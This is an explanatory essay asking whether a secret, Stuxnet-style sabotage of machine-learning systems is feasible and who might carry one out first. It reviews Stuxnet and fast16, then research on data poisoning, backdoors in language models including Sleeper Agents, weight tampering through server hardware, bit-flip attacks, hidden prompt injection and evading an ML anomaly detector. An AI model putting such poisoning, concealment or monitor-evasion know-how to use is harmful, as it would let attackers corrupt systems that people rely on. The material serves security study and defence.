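# Could a Stuxnet-style attack on machine-learning systems occur, and would states, criminals or opportunists act first?

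## What would count as a Stuxnet-style attack on a machine-learning system?

Stuxnet is a computer worm built to damage the machines that enriched uranium at Natanz, a nuclear plant in Iran. A Belarusian antivirus firm discovered it in 2010, and many security researchers regard it as the first known cyberweapon. A machine-learning system is a different kind of target. It consists of a trained model (a program that has learned its behaviour from examples) and the data, software and hardware it needs to run and act. Banks use such systems to catch fraud, and carmakers use them to read road signs. An attack on a machine-learning system is a deliberate act that makes it give wrong outputs or take wrong actions.

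Whether a government or someone else would be first to carry out a Stuxnet-style attack on a machine-learning system depends a good deal on what counts as one. A government might spend years on a secret operation against a single system, as the makers of Stuxnet did with Natanz. Criminals, pranksters or businesses seeking an advantage might act sooner, using cheap methods against whatever targets they can reach. The usual account of Stuxnet is a poor guide to what should count, because it merges two quite different attacks into one.

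### What Stuxnet did

A gas centrifuge is a tall cylinder that spins uranium gas fast enough to separate the lighter atoms, which reactors and bombs need, from the heavier ones. Natanz had thousands of them, in groups of 164 called cascades. Siemens controllers, which are small industrial computers, worked the valves and set the speeds. The plant kept the controllers off the internet, so somebody had to carry the code into the plant.

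The earliest known version, 0.5, spread only through project files for Step 7, the Siemens software engineers use to program the controllers. An infected file could reach an engineer's computer on a removable drive or through ordinary file-sharing. The versions of 2009 and 2010 could also copy themselves from machine to machine, and the 2010 versions carried stolen digital certificates that let them pass for legitimate drivers. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) traced about 12,000 infections back to five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. According to Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* (2014), four were firms that install industrial automation and the fifth was probably Kalaye Electric, where Iran developed its centrifuges, though Kaspersky inferred some of these names. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) argues that contractors with infected laptops and memory sticks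 then unknowingly carried the worm past the guards. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* had proposed much the same route but labelled it speculation.

Once inside, version 0.5 checked whether it had reached one particular plant. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, reconstructs the check. The code read the labels engineers had given each valve and sensor, looking for module numbers from A21 to A28, fifteen stages per cascade and a set number of centrifuges at each stage. This layout fits what outsiders know of Natanz. If the labels matched, the code waited about a month for the plant to settle, then recorded the instruments once a second for 21 seconds. It played the recording in a loop to the controller's own program and the control-room screens while it shut the valves on most of the centrifuges. Gas kept flowing in but could not get out, so the pressure rose. Within a few hours, the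 code gave back control and began waiting again.

It is unclear how much pressure the attackers wanted. McDonald and colleagues found a threshold of five times the normal pressure, enough to do serious damage and perhaps to turn the gas solid. Langner thinks the attackers took care to stop short of that. Wrecking hundreds of centrifuges at once would have made the Iranian engineers look for a cause, whereas rotors that broke early would have looked like more of the problems they already had.

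The second attack, the famous one from 2009, ran on a smaller controller and targeted the speed of the rotors. Falliere and colleagues found that the code checked for at least 33 frequency converters (the power supplies that set a motor's speed) from either of two makers, one Finnish and one Iranian, and then for motors running between 807 and 1,210 hertz. It monitored these motors for about 13 days, drove them towards 1,410 hertz for fifteen minutes, and then returned them to normal operation. About 27 days later it commanded them to slow to 2 hertz and speed up again, which took fifty minutes. After another 27 days the cycle started again.

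Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, calculated that the aluminium rotor flies apart at about 1,410 hertz, but that fifteen minutes was probably too short for the motors to reach that speed. From the usual running speeds, the motors would have reached 1,324 or 1,381 hertz, which might still have shaken a rotor to pieces.

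Langner says that only the valve attack replayed recorded readings, though most accounts say that this second attack, on speed, did so too. The speed attack used the cruder method of suspending the plant's own control program. The numbers in the controller's memory stopped updating, so any screen that read them would have kept showing the last normal speed.

### Who did it, and did it work?

The attribution of Stuxnet to the United States and Israel rests on journalists' sources, though on a fair number of them. The best-known account, The New York Times' *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (2012), cites unnamed participants who described a joint American and Israeli operation, code-named Olympic Games, that began under President Bush and sped up under President Obama. The Washington Post named the same two countries, citing its own official sources, according to a digest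 in Small Wars Journal's *Stuxnet was Work of U.S. and Israeli Experts* (2012). At that point the United States had never admitted to using a cyberweapon. In January 2024 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reported that a Dutch agent had probably planted the malware at the plant. A researcher quoted in Erasmus School of Law's *The Stuxnet Operation* cautions that an active role for the Dutch service is an assumption, and the agent may not have known what he was carrying.

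The damage is harder to establish. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than its usual breakage would explain, and Albright and colleagues thought it reasonable to suspect Stuxnet. But they could not confirm that Natanz had the frequency converters the code searched for, and a bad batch of centrifuges could also have been the cause. The plant's output of enriched uranium rose in the same months. The New York Times' sources also described a loss of nearly 1,000 centrifuges, but they dated it to the summer of 2010, after the worm had become public. If both accounts concern the same centrifuges, one of the dates is wrong.

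Iran's president conceded problems with "a limited number of our centrifuges", and the head of its atomic agency said his people had caught the virus in time. Barzashka (2013) reviewed the data in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* and called the evidence of impact "circumstantial and inconclusive"; she thought the 2009 version might even have helped Tehran on balance. Langner estimated a setback of two years. According to a Cato Institute commentary, Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 to 8,271 kilograms between 2008 and 2013, which is hard to reconcile with crippling damage but does not rule out a delay.

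### Five features

Stuxnet took large resources, though estimates vary. Falliere and colleagues guessed that it took five to ten core developers six months, plus testers and managers. De Volkskrant's figure, according to NL Times, is over a billion dollars. The estimates probably cover different things, since writing the code was only part of the job. Langner reasoned that the attackers must have tested the code on a working cascade filled with real uranium gas, because empty centrifuges behave differently. The New York Times' sources described tests on centrifuges surrendered by Libya and stored at a weapons laboratory in Tennessee.

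Stuxnet infected roughly 100,000 computers, about 60 percent of them in Iran, but the operation was narrow because the code did its damage at a single target. The spread was a way of reaching that target. The sabotage code acted only when it found a particular arrangement of equipment, so it sabotaged nothing on an office computer in another country.

Stuxnet's selective trigger kept the damage narrow. It checked labels, converters and running speeds, then waited a long time before acting. An attack can have a specific target without such a trigger, as when someone breaks into one company's server and spoils everything on it.

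*More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) reproduces a passage in which Langner attributes well over half of Stuxnet's development cost to hiding the attack. The later version was much less careful about concealment, since anyone standing in the hall without ear protection could have heard 164 centrifuges wind down and start up again.

Finally, Stuxnet did its damage by corrupting how the plant worked. The attackers could have wiped the controllers and stopped the plant, but they left it running badly. One of them told The New York Times that they expected the Iranians to blame bad parts, bad engineering or incompetence.

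A Stuxnet-style attack is thus a secret, well-resourced operation that corrupts how one chosen system works, acts only on that target and hides the effect. The operation does not have to succeed, because Stuxnet might not meet that requirement. The attacker does not have to be a government.

### Models, weights and agents

A Siemens controller follows instructions that an engineer wrote, whereas a machine-learning model's behaviour comes from training. During training, a computer runs the model on many examples, measures how wrong each answer is, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. A large model has billions of weights. Inference means using the trained model on new inputs, which normally doesn't change the weights. An AI agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as running code or making payments.

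Symantec's analysts could take the Stuxnet code apart and work out, to the minute, what it would do to a motor. But nobody writes a model's weights line by line, and investigators can't read a hidden purpose from them in the same way.

Attackers have four main ways in, and the first of them leaves the model untouched. Evasion means changing an input so that a trained model misjudges it. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Machine Learning-Powered Networks*, describe cases in which researchers put a small, almost imperceptible sticker on a stop sign and an autonomous vehicle took it for a speed limit sign. The simplest recipe for finding such a change fits on one line:

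x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Here x is the original input, say a photograph, and y is the right answer. L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model is. The gradient ∇ₓL shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the loss. The attacker changes every pixel by the small amount ε in the direction that increases the loss, and the result x′ can look unchanged to a person while the model gets it wrong. Calculating the gradient requires knowing the model's weights. An attacker who doesn't know them can send the model many queries, train a substitute model on the replies, and use it to calculate the change.

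Data poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker plants material in the training data to change what the model learns. Suppose a photo-labelling firm labels trucks as buses whenever they have a yellow square on the door. A model trained on those photographs may learn to call such trucks buses while still identifying every other truck correctly. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the input that activates it, here the yellow square, is called the trigger.

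Weight tampering changes a model's stored numbers directly rather than through training. An intruder on a lender's server might swap the model file for an edited copy that approves any application from one address. This method is the closest of the four to what Stuxnet did to the controllers.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page, file or message that an AI system reads and may follow. The attacker needs no access to the model or its training data. A job applicant, for instance, can put white text on the white background of a CV, telling the screening system to rank this candidate first.

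Whether any of these methods is Stuxnet-style depends on the operation around it. In a hypothetical case, a navy uses a model to pick out submarines in sonar recordings, and a small contractor labels the training recordings. A foreign intelligence service gets into the contractor and plants a backdoor, so that the model misses one class of submarine and recognises all the others. The model passes the navy's tests because nobody tests it with that class. The service needs to know how the navy trains the model and how the service's own submarines sound on the navy's equipment, and it needs a copy of the whole setup to practise on. This operation has all five features. Without the trigger, the model would miss every submarine and the navy would find out in the first week.

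Attacking a submarine-detection model would be easier in one respect than attacking the valves at Natanz, where the attackers had to forge the instrument readings separately. The model's output is itself the reading, so an error stays hidden until someone can check it another way, for example when a sailor sees a periscope.

### What falls outside

People often count three other things as attacks on AI. The first is an attack carried out with AI. A criminal who has a chatbot write a fraudulent email is using the chatbot to attack the recipient. If someone uses a chatbot to help attack a machine-learning system, that does count as an attack on AI, because of its target.

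Stealing a model by copying its weights would not count as a Stuxnet-style attack, because the owner's system works exactly as before. However, the theft can prepare an attack, since the thief can use the copy to calculate evasive inputs exactly. Stealing computing time, for example by mining cryptocurrency on a company's AI servers, would not count either, because it does not change the model's answers.

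Some cases are borderline. If hidden text in an email makes an AI agent forward its owner's files to a stranger, the stranger's aim is theft, but this still counts as an attack on the agent because the agent took a wrong action.

### Attackers and breadth

Who carries out an attack is separate from how many systems it is meant for, though discussions of Stuxnet tend to pair "state" with "precisely targeted". In the table below, an opportunist is someone who happens to have access or a motive, such as a prankster, an activist, an insider or a business seeking promotion. All the examples in the table are invented.

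| Attacker | One target | Many targets |
|---|---|---|
| State | An intelligence service plants a backdoor in one navy's sonar model | A propaganda office fills the web with pages meant to sway any chatbot that reads them |
| Criminal | A gang alters one bank's fraud model so that it passes the gang's transfers | A gang hides the same payment instruction on thousands of pages and waits for AI agents to obey |
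| Opportunist | A dismissed employee mislabels the training data on the way out | A shop puts hidden text on its product pages so that AI shopping assistants recommend it |

Every box has a plausible example. The gang's attack on the bank's fraud model could count as Stuxnet-style if the gang spent enough and hid the effect well enough, but no budget would make the propaganda office's attack count. Most of the right-hand column is mass exploitation, which means using one attack method against many systems with little effort on each.

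The boxes are not equally likely, though. Langner thought organised crime could not replicate a secret enrichment plant, and he expected imitators of Stuxnet to give up precision for scale. Power stations and chemical plants run on similar products from a handful of suppliers, so a method that works on one has a good chance of working on another. Similarly, Wang and colleagues note that the best image classifiers generally use well-known designs, which makes the information an attacker needs fairly easy to get. Attackers without a government's patience are therefore more likely to choose the right-hand column, though a government could use it too.

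### Two meanings of "first"

The public can learn of a later attack years before an earlier one, as happened with Stuxnet. Its makers registered the control servers for version 0.5, the more careful attack, in November 2005. Somebody submitted a sample to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007, but no antivirus company understood it. The speed attack followed in 2009, and its noisier code led to the operation's discovery in 2010. Symantec described version 0.5 only in 2013, and Langner doubts that anyone would have found it without the later, more careless attack. The discovery of fast16, an older sabotage program that stayed hidden for longer, has also made it less certain that Stuxnet was the first weapon of its kind.

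The same bias should apply to machine-learning systems. An attack on thousands of AI agents has thousands of chances to be noticed, especially when victims find money missing, while a backdoor in one sonar model affects a single victim, who believes there is nothing to detect. The first publicly known attack will therefore tend to be broad, even if a secret, narrow one came earlier. A public record without any Stuxnet-style case is thus only weak evidence that none has happened.

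An attack should count as "carried out" from the moment it first acts on a system whose owner has not agreed to it, whether or not it does much damage. This excludes laboratory work, which makes up much of the early record. Wang and colleagues list six notable attack incidents from 2019 to 2022, including ones involving the stop sign, a voice assistant and a spam filter. In all six, the attackers were researchers showing that such attacks were possible.

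## Could someone secretly make a model fail on one chosen target?

Researchers have demonstrated most of the steps in such an attack, but no public demonstration combines them all against a system in real use. An attacker would have to gain access to something the model depends on, alter the model's behaviour, set a trigger that singles out the target, and hide the result. Stuxnet did all four at Natanz. Most experiments on machine-learning systems cover one or two of these steps and assume the rest. Backdoor studies, for example, usually start with an attacker who can already edit the training data.

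### Access

An attacker can reach training data most easily through the public web, because developers gather much of their text and pictures from it. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes how someone with little skill and little money could get material into such a collection. It examines ten popular image datasets, each a list of web addresses with a name or caption for every picture. Anyone training on one must download the pictures, sometimes years after the list was made. By then some of the domain names have expired. A stranger can buy one and put a different picture at the old address, and the next person to download the dataset gets the new picture with the old caption.

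Carlini and colleagues calculated that they could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned pictures, for $60. For $1,000, they could have controlled at least 0.02 percent of any of the ten datasets, and 0.79 percent of the most exposed one. Earlier experiments had planted backdoors by changing about 0.01 percent of a dataset, but the attacker in those experiments could also rewrite the captions, which the buyer of an old domain can't do. Wikipedia had a different weakness. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the site copies its articles for public download in a predictable order, so a vandal who edits a page just before it is copied gets the edit into that copy permanently.

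Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of all ten datasets, and the maintainers of six adopted the check they recommended, which compares each downloaded picture with a digital fingerprint of the original. The check only catches pictures that change after the dataset's makers first record them, so it misses a page that was malicious from the start. Carlini and colleagues also told Wikipedia about the problem with its timetable. At the time, they knew of no real attack of this kind.

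Poisoning public web data is an awkward way to attack a single target, though, because the data may reach every model trained on it. The navy in the sonar example also would not train its model on captioned photographs. An attacker targeting one system would do better to compromise a supplier or the computers that run the model.

Those computers have weaknesses of their own. A data-centre server usually contains a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that lets staff monitor and update the server remotely, even when it is switched off. Security researchers at Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI processors, found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC software and built nine working exploits, according to the company's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*. In June 2025 CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, added a BMC flaw to its catalogue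 of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. Cyber Security News reported that it was the first BMC flaw on the list. The listing is evidence that someone has broken into a server, but it doesn't show that they tampered with a model.

### Alteration

Researchers used to describe the amount of poison an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data. This made large models look fairly safe, because even 0.1 percent of their training text is an enormous amount. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the amount needed grows with the size of the training data. The study was a joint project of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI; and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre for data science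 and AI.

The researchers trained language models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the amount of clean text. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models. Each poisoned document contained a short piece of ordinary text, then the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then several hundred random fragments of words. The aim was to make a model that writes normally until the trigger appears and then produces gibberish.

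The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model processes), or 0.00016 percent of its training text. An attack at the old rate of 0.1 percent would have needed 260 million tokens.

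This is good evidence that a bigger training set does not dilute a small amount of poison. It is much weaker evidence for a Stuxnet-style attack, mainly because the backdoor only produced gibberish. Gibberish is easy to teach because the model only has to stop making sense, whereas a useful backdoor has to produce one particular wrong answer that reads like a right one. Gibberish is also obvious, so users would notice the attack the first time it worked. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviour takes more poisoned documents. In a slightly harder test, they continued training an existing model so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than the percentage.

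The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during the main training run. A harmful backdoor, such as one that gets a chatbot to help with a crime, shows up only after later training has taught the model to refuse. Souly and colleagues say they have not shown that an attack can survive a realistic version of this later training. Anthropic likewise limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". The largest model in the study was also far smaller than today's leading ones, so it is unclear whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant at that size.

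An attacker who can reach the running model does not need training data. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026), published on 29 October, describes a demonstration of weight tampering that the firm carried out in partnership with Nvidia. Eclypsium sells protection for hardware and firmware, so it has an interest in the result. Lyngaas (2026) reported the work for CNN in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*. The researchers remotely changed a model's weights to alter its answers to two sensitive questions. One altered answer gave a far higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and the other told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The tampering took less than a minute and the user noticed nothing wrong, according to the CNN report as carried by Scripps News.

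In the demonstration, the attacker generally had to be on a network that could reach either a BMC or a data processing unit (DPU), a chip that helps run a data centre, and some security settings had to be off. The attacker could then use the DPU to read and rewrite the server's memory, which holds the weights while the model runs. Nvidia's spokesperson told CNN that the company had reviewed "the hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing new to the industry, and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Two outside hardware specialists called the findings credible, and one, Joe FitzPatrick, considered the method fundamentally the same as any other attack through direct access to memory.

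These reactions are compatible because the method of entry is old, but what the researchers chose to overwrite is new. An operator who has turned the protections on is probably safe from this version of the attack, though how many have done so is unknown. The CNN report gives no figures for how the altered models handled other questions, so the demonstration shows that an intruder can change a chosen answer, but not how much the change affects other answers.

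In academic work on memory faults, the attacker has much less control. Computer memory stores bits as tiny electrical charges arranged in rows. In a fault called Rowhammer, rapid, repeated access to one row drains charge from the row beside it until a bit flips from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced this fault for the first time in the memory of a separate Nvidia graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI models. They flipped eight bits across the four sections of memory they attacked.

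Flipping one bit can be enough to wreck a model, because of how computers store weights. A 16-bit weight includes an exponent, which sets the size of the number much as the power of ten does in scientific notation. If the top bit of the exponent flips from 0 to 1, the weight grows by a factor of 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. Lin and colleagues cut the accuracy of five image-recognition models by between 56 and 80 percent by flipping one such bit in each.

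The attacker has to share the graphics processor with the victim, as some cloud customers do, and error correction has to be off. Amazon and Google let customers switch it off, and some have reason to, because on this type of memory it can slow the processor and take up space. But the attack is crude, because the attacker can only flip bits where the memory is weak. A model that suddenly gets most pictures wrong will not stay in service for long. Lin and colleagues mention earlier research that used bit flips to plant backdoors, so more targeted attacks may be possible. Their own attack is closer to wiping the controllers at Natanz than to Stuxnet's hidden sabotage.

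A Stuxnet-style attack on a model would look most like the original in industrial control. Designers of advanced nuclear reactors want them to run remotely, with software that recognises what the reactor is doing and recommends or takes action. *Autonomous System Subversion Tactics* (Spirito, Gomez and colleagues, 2022), a report from Idaho National Laboratory, a US government nuclear research centre, describes six ways to attack such software, including poisoned data, a backdoor in the training environment and deceptive inputs to an access-control system. Teams at Georgia Tech and Idaho State University then attacked prototype models, and each succeeded. Some of the models misclassified transients, sudden changes in a reactor's condition such as the loss of a coolant pump.

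Spirito and colleagues show that models of this type are open to attack. Because the teams worked with simulated plants and testbeds, their work provides much less evidence about whether an outsider could reach a model in a working reactor. Spirito and colleagues recommend that regulators track who can mount such attacks and record cases in their incident databases.

### Trigger

A backdoor that acts on almost nothing is very hard to find by ordinary testing. Suppose the trigger occurs in one input per million, and a tester tries 10,000 inputs at random. The chance that the trigger turns up at least once is

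1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.00995

or about 1 percent. For a 95 percent chance the tester would need about three million inputs. Even then the tester has to notice. A model that is right 98 percent of the time gets about 200 of the 10,000 wrong anyway, and one extra mistake won't stand out.

The calculation assumes random testing, but a careful owner can do better. If a navy suspects that a rival has tampered with its model to hide the rival's submarines, it can test the model on recordings of those submarines. Some tools also search for small changes to an input that would flip the model's answer, so the owner doesn't have to wait for the trigger to appear by chance.

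A rare trigger helps the attacker less once the model is in use. If the system handles five million inputs a day, a one-in-a-million trigger sets off the backdoor by accident about five times a day, giving the owner five chances to investigate. The attacker can avoid this by using a phrase or pattern that never occurs naturally, but then somebody has to put it into the model's input at the right moment. If the trigger is instead a feature the target already has, such as the sound of one class of submarine, nobody has to deliver it, but the attacker has to know exactly how that feature appears in the model's input.

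A backdoor also has to ignore inputs that merely resemble its trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this in a later experiment, in which they trained an 8-billion-weight model from Meta to refuse harmful requests unless three invented Latin-sounding words followed. Of the 1,000 training examples, 100 were poisoned. The model complied with 96 percent of harmful requests that carried the trigger and refused all of those without it. When the words were similar but wrong, it still refused 93 percent of the time. That is fairly precise for a chatbot, since hardly anyone will type three nearly correct nonsense words by chance. The same error rate in a sonar backdoor would worry its makers, because many vessels sound somewhat alike. The backdoor would hide some that the navy already knew were there, and the navy could notice the failure.

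The same researchers found that a backdoor can become more precise with further training. In their language-switching experiment, the backdoor at first responded to some inputs that only resembled the trigger. After more training on clean text, it responded almost exclusively to the real trigger, and that response weakened only slowly. An attacker who poisons the data early may therefore get a more precise backdoor than one who does it late.

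### Concealment

The people who might notice a backdoor include the testers who accept the model, the staff who monitor it, and the users who act on its answers. Testers are probably the easiest to get past. When Souly and colleagues gave a backdoored language model eight standard tests, no score differed from the clean model's by more than one percentage point.

A hardware attack called HAMLOCK goes further and leaves almost nothing to find for testers who examine only the model. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026) describes how researchers at the universities of Tennessee and Florida split a backdoor between the model and the chip that runs it. They adjusted at most three of the model's neurons (the small units that pass numbers through the network) to give unusually high values when the trigger appears. On its own, the model still classifies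 the picture correctly. One circuit added to the chip detects the high values, and another then pushes the final answer towards the attacker's choice.

With both halves in place, the simplest version misclassified every picture that carried the trigger, across four sets of test images. The software half alone did so less than 1 percent of the time, and two well-known tools for spotting tampered models found nothing. Two common ways of cleaning a model, retraining it on good examples and removing suspect parts, did not weaken the attack. HAMLOCK comes closer to a Stuxnet-style attack than any other laboratory result here, since it combines a selective trigger with a believable wrong answer and good concealment. It assumes that someone can put the circuits into the chip at a design house or factory and get the matching model onto that chip, which requires a patient organisation with people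 in the right positions.

In a plant, the attacker also has to deal with monitoring, and some monitoring systems are themselves trained models. Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Beyond the Image Domain*, showed how to hide an attack from one of these. The team, mostly from Imperial College London, used recorded data from a water-treatment testbed, in which real attacks had overflowed a tank, emptied it too far or tried to burst a pipe. They trained a model on normal operation to predict the next water level and rate of flow. Their detector then kept a running total of the model's errors:

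Cₜ = Cₜ₋₁ + max(0, rₜ − μ − σ)

Here rₜ is the gap between the observed and predicted reading at time t, and μ and σ are the average gap and its usual spread in normal operation. Small gaps add nothing to the total C, but a run of large ones pushes it over a threshold and sets off the alarm. A matching total tracks gaps in the other direction. Without interference, the detector caught all three attacks.

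Stuxnet's valve attack replayed old readings. Zizzo and colleagues instead left the sensor readings true and falsified the valve and pump data sent to the detector, so that the model predicted the water would rise. The overflow then looked normal, and the error totals for both sensors stayed below the alarm threshold. The error jumped as soon as the false data stopped, so a real attacker would have to keep up the deception or plan how to end it.

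The attacker in the experiment had perfect knowledge of the detector and of how the water behaves. Zizzo and colleagues found knowledge of the water's behaviour crucial, and they argue that anyone attempting more than a very simple attack on a plant would need such knowledge anyway, as Stuxnet's makers did. The experiment also had no human operator, who might have checked the tank.

Eclypsium tampered with a model while it was running. If an intruder does this by changing only the copy of the weights in memory, inspecting the file on disk won't reveal the change. But a restart would normally reload the clean file and undo the attack. Altering the file itself makes the change last, but leaves evidence on disk.

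Users may be the easiest to deceive, because they already expect models to make mistakes. Scripps News' copy of the CNN report describes a spring 2026 case in which a chatbot falsely told an American military analyst that a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear components, and the US military almost boarded the ship. Nobody has suggested tampering, but tampering might have produced exactly the same result, and investigators would have had an innocent explanation for it.

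### Obstacles to a lasting backdoor

Stuxnet's later attack ran in cycles of nearly a month. A backdoor in a model would have to last at least that long to have a comparable effect, and several obstacles make that difficult.

The attacker seldom knows what happens to the data. Developers filter what they collect, remove duplicates and mix sources in proportions they don't disclose. As The Decoder notes in its report on the 250-document study, attackers still have to get their documents into the training data. The figure of 250 counts only the documents that reach the model. If a developer's filters let through one planted page in a hundred, the attacker has to plant 25,000, and that many pages with similar oddities are easier to spot. A government could get round this through ordinary espionage, which intelligence services are good at, by stealing the details of the pipeline or placing someone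 inside it. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often get the examples for later training from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, though they add that few people have studied how practical this is.

Retraining is harder to judge because the evidence is mixed. When Souly and colleagues gave their German-switching model a simulated version of safety training, the backdoor almost disappeared. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, 50 to 100 corrective examples sharply weakened a similar backdoor but did not remove it. However, those examples were German questions with English answers, so they directly opposed the behaviour the attacker had planted. Training a chatbot to refuse harmful requests similarly opposes a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers. Routine retraining would not oppose a backdoor that hides one class of submarine, because that would take correctly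 labelled recordings of that class, which the attacker had removed. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found in *Sleeper Agents* that some backdoors persisted through standard safety training, particularly in larger models, but they had inserted theirs after the main training run. A well-resourced attacker could practise on a copy and choose a behaviour that the owner's retraining is unlikely to affect. An attacker with continued access to the supplier could also plant the material again.

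Replacing the model is a more serious obstacle. Companies that sell chatbots release new models every few months, and a backdoor in the old weights is lost when they are replaced. Poisoned data can affect the new model too if the developer reuses it. HAMLOCK's circuits would still be on the chip, but a new model would lack the adjusted neurons they monitor. A factory or a navy may keep the same model for years, especially if any change requires a new round of approval. This obstacle is therefore weakest where a state would most want to attack. An attacker targeting a commercial system that changes often would have to break in repeatedly, risking discovery each time.

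Redundant sensors limit what a compromised model can do. A plant may measure pressure, temperature and flow separately, and these readings are physically related, so a false reading for one has to be consistent with the others. Zizzo and colleagues managed this for two sensors on one tank, with complete knowledge of the process. Doing it for a whole plant would take far more work, probably including building a replica. Even an accurate replica wouldn't help against a mechanical float that cuts off the pump when the tank is full, because an attacker can't change the float over a network. They would have to send someone to disable it or choose a form of damage that it doesn't prevent.

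Human checks depend on someone having another way to find out the truth. A patient with chest pain may ring a doctor, and an analyst who reads that an invasion of Taiwan is likely can look for troop movements. But a sonar operator who hears nothing has little reason to go and look. Even a well-resourced attacker cannot guarantee that people will trust a wrong answer, but it can choose a system whose users have no quick second opinion and keep the errors small enough to pass for ordinary ones. Small errors do less damage, however, and the attacker may never learn whether they did any.

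## What has kept precise sabotage rare, and is AI changing that?

The closest precedent for secretly corrupting a model is fast16, although the software it attacked used no machine learning. Its two main files date from July and August 2005, but the security firm SentinelOne did not identify it publicly until April 2026, in SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026). Unlike Stuxnet, which attacked centrifuges, fast16 changed only the results of engineering calculations, leaving engineers to draw the wrong conclusions.

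### How fast16 changed the results

Engineers use LS-DYNA and AUTODYN to simulate violent events such as car crashes and explosions. Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed that fast16 targeted both programs. SentinelLABS had already suspected that LS-DYNA was a target, along with a Chinese engineering program and one that models water.

fast16 installed itself between the disk and the rest of Windows. When someone opened a program, it checked whether the program came from an Intel compiler (software that turns a programmer's code into instructions for a processor). It then compared those instructions with 101 patterns and altered the ones that matched on their way into memory, so the file on the disk stayed the same. The patterns were very selective. SentinelLABS ran them against a large collection of software from the period, and fewer than ten files matched two or more.

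Even inside the right program, fast16 usually did nothing. Symantec found three routines for changing results, each with its own conditions. The LS-DYNA routine first checked that the user had chosen one of three formulas for high explosives. It then waited until part of the simulation reached five times its starting value and the simulated material reached a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium normally has a density of about 19, and according to Symantec, it can reach 30 only in an implosion bomb, where explosives crush it from all sides.

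From that point, the routine lowered the pressure on a sliding scale:

p′ = p · (1 − 0.99 · (ρ − 30) / 30)

Here p is the correct pressure, p′ is the altered pressure and ρ is the density, between 30 and 60. At 30 the two pressures are the same. At 33 the altered pressure is about 10 percent too low, and at 60 it would be 1 percent of the correct figure, though the simulation did not have to reach that density. The AUTODYN routine worked similarly, but its slope depended on the version of the program. At a density of 33, its four settings would have lowered the pressure by 6 to 27 percent. The remaining routine was cruder and cut some values straight to a tenth.

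The gradual start probably helped to hide the tampering. In Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, the physicist David Albright, whose team also studied the losses at Natanz, says engineers would probably not have noticed a drop of 1 to 5 percent. The LS-DYNA routine keeps the error below 5 percent up to a density of about 31.5. Symantec thinks an expert might still have noticed the tampering, because fast16 changed individual values, which then no longer matched the rest of the simulation.

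An engineer who doubts a result can rerun the simulation on another computer. fast16 copied itself through shared folders to other Windows computers on the local network and ran there too, so the second computer would make the same mistake as the first and appear to confirm the result. SentinelLABS thinks the attackers let fast16 spread for this reason. That is plausible, though spreading would also have helped them reach the right computers. Unlike Stuxnet, fast16 checked each new machine's address and stayed on the local network. It also did not spread from a computer that had any of 18 security products.

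### What nobody has proved

Nobody has proved who wrote fast16. In 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked a file from the NSA, the American electronic intelligence agency. The file listed programs that NSA operators might find on a target's computer, so that they could avoid clashing with other countries' hackers. The entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on". The NSA apparently did not mind fast16, which fits an American or allied tool. Zero Day reports that the United States, Israel or another ally was the likely author.

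The evidence about the victims is also indirect. Researchers have found only one version of fast16, uploaded to a public malware-scanning site, and the code doesn't name its target. Homeland Security Newswire's *Fast 16 Malware Aimed at Undermining Proliferant State Nuclear Weapons Programs*, which reposts an analysis by nuclear specialists, calls Iran a credible target. A 2024 review of 157 academic publications, cited by The Hacker News, concluded that Iran had probably used software like LS-DYNA in work related to nuclear weapons. Zero Day says nuclear experts are certain that the target was Iran, but Albright, whom it quotes, says he can't exclude North Korea or possibly Syria.

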